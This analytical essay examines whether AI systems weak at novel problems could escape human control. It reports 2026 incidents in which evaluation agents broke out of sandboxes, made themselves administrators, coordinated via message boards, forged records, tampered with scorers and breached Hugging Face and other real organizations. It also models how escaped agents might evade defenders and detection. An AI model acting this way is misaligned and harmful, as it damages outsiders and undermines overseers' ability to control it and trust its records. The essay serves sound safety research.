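In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more in human working time, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. This is good evidence that agents can keep going on well-defined technical work. It is much weaker evidence that they can handle novel problems, because a task that takes a person days can still be routine, while an unfamiliar puzzle may take only a few minutes.

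METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of similar length. A task is messier if, for example, the agent gets no clear feedback, the environment changes while it is working, or it can't undo a mistake. An escape would probably involve all of these, so the finding supports the skeptics. However, messiness combines novelty with other difficulties, such as irreversible mistakes, which do as much damage in familiar situations as in new ones.

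In the replication tests, the agents met unexpected obstacles, but those obstacles almost never changed during the test. Pan and colleagues configured their computers to be inconvenient before the agent started, Palisade's targets did not defend themselves, and nobody was there to change AISI's network. These conditions are close to those under which Chollet conceded that memorization could automate almost anything.

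A better test of premise 2 would change something after the agent had started. Researchers could run the same model on the same task with no change, with a familiar change, and with an unfamiliar change that people find equally easy to deal with. Suppose the success rates were 80%, 70% and 40%. The change itself would then account for a drop of ten percentage points, and its unfamiliarity for another 30. Giving the agent more tries would show whether persistence could make up those 30 points.

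### Did Astra's grasp of novelty make it more dangerous?

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or a service that the real targets rely on. According to The Next Web, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the agent's assignment. AISI had turned off OpenAI's misuse filters, called classifiers.

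Astra also did far better than Sol on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It is tempting to connect the two results and conclude that better handling of novelty made Astra more dangerous. But an agent completes an unrequested attack only if it tries one and the attempt works, so the rate is a product:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

The completion rates alone don't show whether Astra completed more attacks than Sol because it was more capable or because it tried more often. If both models had attempted an attack in 40% of runs, Astra would have succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, and the difference would be entirely due to ability. The same completion rates would result if both had succeeded in 80% of their attempts, but Astra had tried in 36.5% of runs and Sol in about 8%. The difference would then be entirely due to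 inclination.

Even a difference in ability may not necessarily come from fluid intelligence. Astra might have more knowledge of computer security, make fewer routine errors or keep better track of a long task. The models' inclinations could differ because OpenAI trained them to interpret instructions differently, or because one of them more often identified the test as a possible simulation. With only two models to compare, any of these differences could explain the result.

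By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, drawing on the company's own tests, describes the model as less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because a model may be more careful than another in most situations but less careful in a few. In a 9 September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

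A comparison of more models confirms that they differ in more than ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure only if the agent achieved a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although the two had similar capabilities. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each model evaded monitoring.

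The researchers also gave each model a risk score by multiplying its scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. The risk score correlated strongly (0.84) with the models' average failure rates, but some agreement was likely because the researchers built the simulated cases from the same motives and abilities that went into the score.

The researchers also tested some Qwen models with and without written reasoning, keeping the underlying model the same. Reasoning made these models more capable and also strengthened their misaligned motives. So a change meant to improve a model's thinking can also alter what it tries to do.

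### What the October 2026 review concludes

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to loss of control, including agency, deception and autonomous replication. Fluid intelligence is not one of the eight. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

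They conclude that loss of control is "weakly plausible", by which they mean that some evidence points toward it but has serious limitations, not that it is unlikely. No study earned the top rating for how well its results would carry over to the real world. METR's time-horizon paper, which they used as evidence on agency, got the middle rating on all three questions.

The reviewers gave autonomous replication the lower label "speculative" because their rules assign that label when the evidence is tied. They found only two suitable studies and thought both measured replication reasonably well. They counted Pan and colleagues as evidence for the ability and RepliBench as evidence against it. But the two studies hardly contradict each other, because an agent can complete an easy version of the whole process and still fail at some of the harder parts.

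The review is also out of date in places, as Uuk and colleagues acknowledge. They stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not assess the Palisade experiment, the simulated network attack or the test of Astra. They rated situational awareness as "weakly implausible", but in April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures, and inferred who one of its human operators was.

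The ratings also depend on judgment. More generous scoring would raise replication to "weakly plausible" and agency to "highly plausible", while stricter scoring would make both speculative. The reviewers favoured influential studies, which probably gave them too many striking positive results, and they left out passive loss of control.

Better experiments could fix some of these problems, but they may not settle whether results carry over to the real world. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run fully realistic tests for the most dangerous properties. For example, testing whether an agent could survive on the open internet while people tried to remove it would require releasing it there.

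## What did AI agents do outside their limits in 2026?

In laboratory tests of hacking and replication, the obstacles rarely changed while the agent was working. In the summer of 2026, agents encountered real networks whose owners could respond. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each reported that agents taking cybersecurity tests had attacked outsiders without being asked to.

### A test with impossible tasks

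The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. An agent succeeds if it retrieves a "flag", secret data that proves it got in. The agents were told to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks can't be done that way. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

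The agents in the attack ran on two models. About 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. These shares come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

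The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed-off computing environments with no direct internet access, but they could install software from a store that OpenAI ran for all of them. Agents had been misusing this store since the spring. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open the online files it needed to complete a spreadsheet attacked the store to try to get onto the internet. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and started leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the store.

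OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages through the store, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The store crashed under the load on 4 July, and investigators found that agents had made themselves administrators. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again just after midnight on 8 July.

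### How 700 agents came to attack Hugging Face

Late that day, an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders in the store and that other agents would see the folder names. It wrote a request for help as a folder name. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages in the same way, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

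In the first hour, one agent suggested calculating the flags from published information about the benchmark, and another later confirmed that this gave the right answers. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that a scorer would check their records and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to get around this check, which OpenAI's version didn't have.

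An agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and assigned other agents to replace the target programs with easier ones, forge the records or tamper with the scoring. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances. The agents set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing a plan, and added cryptographic signatures after one agent accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues did not see the agents find a general way to fool the scorer.

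The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, because the agents were looking for records of earlier ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that were visible in a public dataset. Early the next morning, the same agent worked out how to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their files, and hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join in. That afternoon, another agent got the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of computers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

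About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined in.

### What were the agents after?

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications closely.

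In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts don't support the suggestion about cheating. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some agents asked themselves whether the attack was ethical, and one refused to take part. The transcripts do support the employee's view. Another agent held a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, and it decided not to do either, though it continued the intrusion.

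In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also tested a way to make their records show one command while they ran another. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

Most of the transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, so their account may be too charitable to the agents. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

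### How the attack ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, but they don't know what. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. One of them concluded from the error messages that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that its login had stopped working.

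On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face didn't know whose agent it was and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day only as a customer concerned about its own data.

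Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July, it compared stolen credentials with Hugging Face, realised that its own models were probably responsible and stopped the evaluations. It removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of internal models, but it found one more version still running and stopped it on 29 July.

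The agents have no known access left. They depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew what was happening. Under Bengio and colleagues' definition, this was an unauthorized action rather than loss of control, although it lasted 12 days after the agents regained internet access. It is less clear whether it meets the UN panel's looser definition, under which people lose control if they can't reliably constrain or stop a system. OpenAI had tried and failed to constrain the agents in early July, but it had not yet tried to shut them all down.

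### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which a model had broken into real systems, belonging to three organizations in all. The earliest incidents dated from April. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left them connected.

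In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 read that employees of a made-up company had to install a software package that didn't exist, and decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an account on the public package registry, which required an email address, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find a free number or the money to buy one, but eventually found an email provider that let it sign up. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 had realised that publishing it on the real internet would be an attack,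 but convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the company was real, it stopped without anyone telling it to.

The intrusions relied mostly on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic reports no attempt by a model to copy itself or deliberately escape. The unauthorized actions were brief, but people discovered some of them only months later.

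### A fake campaign on GitHub

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and it did not tell them to leave outsiders alone. Agents misused that access in 10 runs, taking 19 separate actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case in AISI's *Incident Report*, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public offers to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

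This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's security team noticed data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI ended all the runs within an hour and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. The agents again acted without authorization, and they are not known to have kept any access.

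### Improvisation or known techniques?

The agents used an exposed password, which is one of the oldest tricks in hacking, and OpenAI writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". But its agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software store. This is not conclusive evidence of fluid intelligence, because a model that has studied thousands of flaws can find another of the same type without a new method.

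The message board looks more inventive, since nobody designed it and the agents rebuilt it in another form after OpenAI's repairs, but the internal model had practised this kind of behaviour in training. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when earlier agents were using the first boards. Over one of its training runs, serious unauthorized communication and attempts to get around the environment's limits both rose sharply, and both sometimes earned rewards. By July, working around a closed sandbox was at least partly a familiar skill for this model. That is hardly reassuring, because the threat modelers argue that an agent can do a great deal with familiar skills.

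Persistence evidently mattered too. Tasks no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when allowed to reason for longer.

Only some of the agents needed to be inventive. One agent found both the exposed credentials and the way to make the servers reveal their files, and another was the first to get the servers to run its commands. Hundreds of others could then reuse these discoveries, much like the cooperating copies in the 40-step plan. A test of a single agent could easily miss what such a group can do.

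The agents' worst mistakes were about their own situation, and neither mistake stopped them. The agents at OpenAI imagined a check that didn't exist, which gave hundreds of them a reason to attack Hugging Face. Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation, so it no longer had a reason not to publish the package.

### Were these just badly run tests?

Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because its models had been told that they couldn't reach the internet. That fairly describes most of what Mythos 5 and the research model did, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model carried on after recognising a real company. Willison similarly held the testers responsible, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task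 without overstepping, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

These were also tests of hacking, in which an agent's job is to attack something. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the software and instructions that customers' models have, and their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The July incidents are therefore not good evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. But OpenAI had forbidden its agents to use any weakness except the specified one, so the attack on Hugging Face went against their instructions, and the agent that attacked the software store on 8 May was only meant to complete a spreadsheet.

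The incidents were also rare in Anthropic's tests, occurring in six of 141,006 runs. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that disclosures from two laboratories "do not establish an industry pattern". AISI's rate was far higher, at 10 in 122, but AISI gave its agents a hard challenge and open internet access. Neither figure is enough to infer a general rate.

Skeptics can also point out that the agents did little lasting damage. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent. The agents were looking for information about a test, and at least one refrained from an action that would have done more harm. The agents' goals therefore partly limited the damage, which supports goal skepticism more than the view that the agents could not have done worse.

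There is more reason to doubt how AI companies frame these incidents than whether they happened. OpenAI, for instance, says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the investigators from METR and Redwood did not assess the company's safeguards. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators wondered whether the disclosures were a stunt to show off powerful products, and AI companies do profit from a reputation for powerful models. But Hugging Face announced the attack, and had gone to law enforcement, before anyone knew that OpenAI was involved. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and Anthropic admitted that its models had used basic techniques.

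### What low scores did not prevent

Opus 4.7's predecessor scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, and its successor scored 1.5%, so Opus 4.7 presumably scored about as low. It still broke into a real company in four runs, without help from other agents. A very low score on unfamiliar games evidently doesn't prevent a model from taking unauthorized action against a poorly defended target.

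GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case. It scored 7.8% in the official test, but OpenAI reported 38.3% with memory features switched on. The agents in ExploitGym seem to have had at least some of those features. At Hugging Face, Sol's agents mostly reused what others had found. One repeated an attack another agent had already developed, then tried and failed to extend its access. The internal model made most of the discoveries, and without a score for it, nobody can say whether those discoveries required more fluid intelligence than Sol has.

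The incidents also can't show whether a high scorer would have done more. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved. The model that regained administrator access on 19 July belongs to the same family, but OpenAI had trained it differently.

These incidents barely test the separate question of whether a low scorer could stay out of human control. None of the agents had to find and keep its own computers. Hugging Face locked agents out on 13 July, and the ones that noticed seem to have waited or given up, but the main coordinators had already stopped running. There was a better test in early July, when OpenAI made repairs and restarted its evaluations, and the agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day. But they could do this only because OpenAI had restarted the evaluations, whereas an escaped system would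 have to keep itself running while people tried to shut it down.

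## Would defenders who change their methods stop such a system?

In early July 2026, OpenAI's agents had to get past only one round of repairs. An escaped system would face repeated repairs by people who were also trying to switch it off. This is the skeptics' best argument, and it doesn't depend on AI systems being stupid.

Chollet conceded that memorization can automate almost anything as long as the situation stays the same. But once people notice an intruder, they change the situation on purpose. They patch the flaw it came in through, replace the stolen passwords, block the addresses it uses and search other networks for the same traces. Defenders would choose these changes to disrupt an escaped system, whereas the self-driving car in Chollet's example meets differences in London that nobody designed to disrupt it.

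The escaped system's developer would have a further advantage because it would still have the original model. Its staff could run copies in a sealed network and try one countermeasure after another to see which work, while the escaped system could not practice against those countermeasures in advance.

Suppose the system starts with 20 methods for getting into computers and staying there, and each working method has a 50% chance of failing in any month because defenders have dealt with it. If the system never learns a new one, the chance that all 20 have failed after six months is

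(1 − 0.5⁶)²⁰ ≈ 73%

If the monthly chance is only 5%, about 15 of the 20 still work after six months. Both figures are invented, but they show why the skeptics care so much about what happens after discovery, since even a very large stock of familiar skills can run out.

### Electricity, repairs and hardware

An escaped system would also need energy and repairs, which people supply. The researcher Blair Fix made this evolutionary argument in June 2023 on his blog, Economics from the Top Down. He wrote that organisms stay alive through competence at surviving and reproducing, most of which involves no understanding, as when birds fly without a theory of aerodynamics. Machines have no comparable competence, he argued, because people power and repair them. He wrote that if people stopped maintaining the computers behind ChatGPT, its intelligence would last "a few seconds at best", and he predicted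 that a ChatGPT let loose in the wild would go extinct. He doubted that anything except a very long process of evolution could produce a machine that sustains itself.

Fix is right that today's AI systems could not outlive the people who run the power stations. But an escaped system could use machines that people keep running anyway, which also answers Chollet's similar point about power. Viruses, one of Fix's own examples, have no metabolism and rely on their hosts' cells to copy them, yet they have done very well. His argument is therefore strong against a system that tries to replace humanity, but much weaker against one that depends on it.

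Fix's claim that survival takes competence rather than comprehension is also hard to reconcile with the argument from fluid intelligence. If the claim is right, a system with the right competences could in principle survive without any fluid intelligence.

Hardware is a more practical limit. One of the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending one copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 72 minutes, and an ordinary office computer would run it very slowly, if at all. The leading models are probably much larger. Machines that can run them are expensive, and whoever pays for one is likely to notice unexpected use.

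An agent could avoid this by keeping only its harness and notes on a stolen computer and buying access to a model from an AI company. It would then be small and easy to move, but the company could close its account.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that what matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today hardly differ biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools allow them to change the planet's climate.

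Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. They worry less about this than many safety researchers do, because they think people can stop a capable system from becoming a powerful one. Their methods mostly come from existing engineering. A program should get only the access its task requires, a rule that security engineers call least privilege. Circuit breakers should halt it when it crosses a preset limit, and designers should make its actions reversible where they can. They rely mainly on defences that also work against human criminals, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, to counter an agent that escapes and copies itself. They expect AI to help defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers find them.

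None of this assumes that AI is bad at new problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely partly on how organizations adopt technology. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it anything important to do. This is good reason to think people will hand over power slowly, but it doesn't help when a system takes access that nobody gave it, as agents did at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Stopping such a system depends entirely on security, which failed for days at OpenAI.

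*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes its claim that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. It also objects to the inference that AI is continuous with earlier technologies because its effects will be gradual, since a technology could spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it.

After the break-ins of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor moved somewhat closer to their critics' view. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay on their website, AI as Normal Technology, maintains that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But it calls the control of AI agents "not a solved problem" and says that people will be able to control more capable agents only if they invest enough in doing so. Their reassurance therefore depends on work that companies have not yet done.

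### Narayanan's exception

Narayanan had already stated another condition in July 2026, in a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul. According to the transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he thinks the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and he gave recursive self-improvement as the example. He argued that even this would not automatically produce superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. For example, if a clinical trial needs thousands of patients and ten years, an AI system can't shorten it by thinking harder. In an interview that year, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats a valid worry, but saw many bottlenecks between a rise in capability and such effects.

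The exception matters for the argument about defenders because a system that could do the research needed to improve itself could presumably also find new attacks more quickly. But training a successor would take a lot of computing power, so it would more likely happen in a company's data centre before an escape than on stolen machines after one.

Narayanan's keynote also contains some evidence for the skeptics. His team at Princeton measured agents' reliability as well as their success rates. They count robustness, how well an agent copes with small changes in its environment, as one part of reliability. Over about two years, success rates rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. That figure combines robustness with consistency, judging one's own work and avoiding irreversible damage. It therefore doesn't show how well agents handle change in particular,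 though an escaped system would need all four.

He also hypothesized that people solve hard problems by improving how they represent them, sometimes overnight, and that current systems can't do this. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand for unfamiliar games while playing them, which looks like a modest example of what he thought was missing.

Narayanan expects a race between people who use AI and AI systems acting alone, and he thinks people can win it. This seems plausible for computer networks, because the defenders could use the same models as the escaped system and would know their own networks better. But they would have to use those advantages, and the history of computer security gives reason to doubt that they would.

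### What computer worms managed without intelligence

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It has no intelligence, so it tests how long a program with fixed methods can survive while people try to remove it.

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that guessed passwords and exploited flaws in common network programs. It was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy. Morris foresaw that administrators might fake a positive answer, so he had it install itself anyway one time in seven. This rate was so high that copies piled up and slowed the machines to a crawl. By a rough estimate, the worm reached 6,000 of the about 60,000 computers then on the internet. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for stopping it, but the disruption delayed the message. Programmers at several universities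 took the worm apart and circulated fixes within about a day, and most sites had removed it within a few days.

Conficker, which researchers first detected in November 2008, lasted far longer. It used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before, but in January 2009 an estimated 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch.

| Date | Estimated number of computers with Conficker |
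|---|---|
| January 2009 | 9 to 15 million |
| Mid-2010 to mid-2011 | 1.7 million |
| Mid-2015 | 400,000 |
| 2019 | 500,000 |

The estimates come from different counting methods, so the apparent rise after 2015 may not be real.

Conficker adapted in its first months because its human creators kept rewriting it. Each copy calculated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for new instructions, so the creators only had to register one of them. In February 2009, Microsoft, the organizations that manage internet addresses and several security companies began working together to block the registrations. Within weeks, the creators released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, of which each copy tried 500. If the creators registered a single address, about 1% of the copies would find it that day. They also let copies pass updates directly to one another.

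The last known version appeared in April 2009. The defenders considered their greatest success to be keeping the authors from taking control of the infected machines, and their greatest failure to be leaving those machines infected because they could not clean them. For the next ten years, at least hundreds of thousands of copies kept running with unchanged methods and apparently nobody in charge.

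So a program can escape its maker's control and outlast a well-organized attempt to remove it without any ability to adapt. The patch against Conficker's main method was released before the worm appeared, but the worm survived on machines whose owners did not install it. Its survival therefore depended more on the slowest defenders than on the best ones.

But neither worm gained any power. Conficker did cause trouble. The French navy had to ground aircraft that could not download their flight plans, and one version of the worm installed software that sent spam. Yet even with millions of computers under its control, it did only what it was programmed to do. An AI agent might find other uses for those computers, so the worms' harmlessness is only weak evidence that an escaped agent would be harmless too. Their survival is also weaker evidence than it looks that an agent would survive, because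 a large model can't fit unnoticed on a neglected office computer as a worm can.

### What could defenders see?

Defenders can't adapt to something they haven't noticed. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, an AI scientist at Harvard, says that to shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace a harmful act to the agent, find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for it, and have some way to force a shutdown. He points out that the hardware might be in a country where the United States has no practical enforcement power.

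Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, asked how much of this outsiders could do with public information. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, open-source investigation and AI safety, and drew up a list of 12 traces that an uncontrolled system might leave. Four of them show the range:

| Trace | How feasible to monitor | How much it would reveal |
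|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI system manipulates or disobeys them | High | High |
| Network traffic to the companies that run large models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections or copying between servers | Low, but high with a regulator's access | High |
| Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Medium | Low, because it is easy to mimic |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects conversations of the first kind. It searched more than 183,000 published transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. There were almost five times as many in the last month as in the first, though some of that growth may be due to more people using agents and posting the results.

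For detecting an actual escape, the interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to model providers. An agent that relies on a leading model has to send every step of its reasoning to a computer that can run the model, and a small number of cloud companies own most such computers. Those companies could see a good deal of the agent's activity and could cut it off. Outsiders could see much less if the agent ran entirely on its own hardware. Copying between servers is perhaps the clearest sign of an escape, but it is also the hardest of the four to detect without special access.

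Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public information can reveal anomalies but can't by itself detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. When they published in June 2026, they had no confirmed incident to test their methods on. By August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had rated three incidents at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 scale of loss-of-control risk. The attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to detect by monitoring traffic, because the agents ran inside OpenAI, where heavy use of its models is normal.

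That summer, even the organizations running the agents took days or months to find out what the agents had done, while an agent in Palisade's test spread to new computers within hours.

### How a system could keep up

An escaped system could keep learning even though its model's weights don't change while it works. An agent can write down what failed and consult the notes later, and other copies can read them too, as the agents at OpenAI read one another's messages. With enough computing power and some skill at machine learning, it could also train its model further on its own successes and failures.

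Replacing the model might be easier still. An escaped agent could switch to a better open-weight model whenever a company published one, much as the Claude and GPT agents in Palisade's experiment installed Qwen, and keep its notes and its task. AI developers would then be supplying its upgrades, as Conficker's creators did for their worm, but without knowing it. The new model might refuse the task, though, as some models do.

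None of these routes requires the escaped system to have much fluid intelligence, since the new methods come from its records or from someone else's research. But they are slower than insight, and even a newer model would not have been trained on a countermeasure that nobody has written about yet.

Past attempts to remove malicious software suggest that defenders leave gaps. In 2011 the FBI reduced Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, by 90% in the United States but by only 75% worldwide. Europol and the security company Symantec took down Ramnit, another such network, in 2015. New infections appeared about nine months later, and by January 2017 Ramnit was among the five most active programs for stealing banking details. Criminals ran both networks and could repair them, so these cases show how defenders fare against opponents who adapt at a human pace.

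A system might also achieve its goal before defenders caught up. The WannaCry worm hit more than 300,000 computers in May 2017 and caused losses of up to $4 billion, although the main outbreak lasted only about three days. A security researcher stopped most of it by registering a web address that every copy checked. This was not loss of control in the sense Bengio and colleagues use, because people recovered. A system that escaped control for a short time would cause such a loss only if it used that time to gain something people couldn't take back, such as hidden copies or influence over the training of its successor.

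The race between the two sides can be put in numbers. Suppose the system acquires *f* new methods a month, and each works for *L* months on average before defenders disable it. In the long run it will have *f* × *L* working methods on average. If new methods turn up at random and fail independently, the share of the time in which it has none at all is

e^(−*fL*)

If the system gets one new method a month and each works for three months on average, it has no working method only 5% of the time. If defenders cut that average to a week, the figure rises to 78%. The system can sometimes survive these gaps, because a hidden copy can wait, but it can't replace what it loses during them.

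Fluid intelligence would raise *f*, but so would persistence, shared notes and newer models. Good security lowers *L* only where people apply it, and a system can look for places where they don't. The skeptics are right about an escaped system if defenders disable its methods faster than it finds or receives new ones, in every place with hardware it could use, and before it gains anything lasting.

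## Could poor novelty scores justify calling a system safe?

A developer can't know before releasing a model whether defenders would win a race against it, but still has to decide how closely to guard it. Suppose a company wants to give a model that scores 5% on ARC-AGI-3 wide internet access with little monitoring, arguing that a model so bad at unfamiliar problems could not escape. Less monitoring would save computing power. OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A regulator would have to decide whether the 5% score justifies going without such monitoring.

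### Safety cases and the inability argument

Companies in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to justify calling a system safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write one. In its version, the developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during a stated period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

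"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts arguments that a system is safe into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who can't walk yet (inability), is in jail (control), or is honest (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). The company with the 5% model is making an inability argument. Such an argument has to hold even if someone removes every restriction on the model, which is why it would make monitoring unnecessary.

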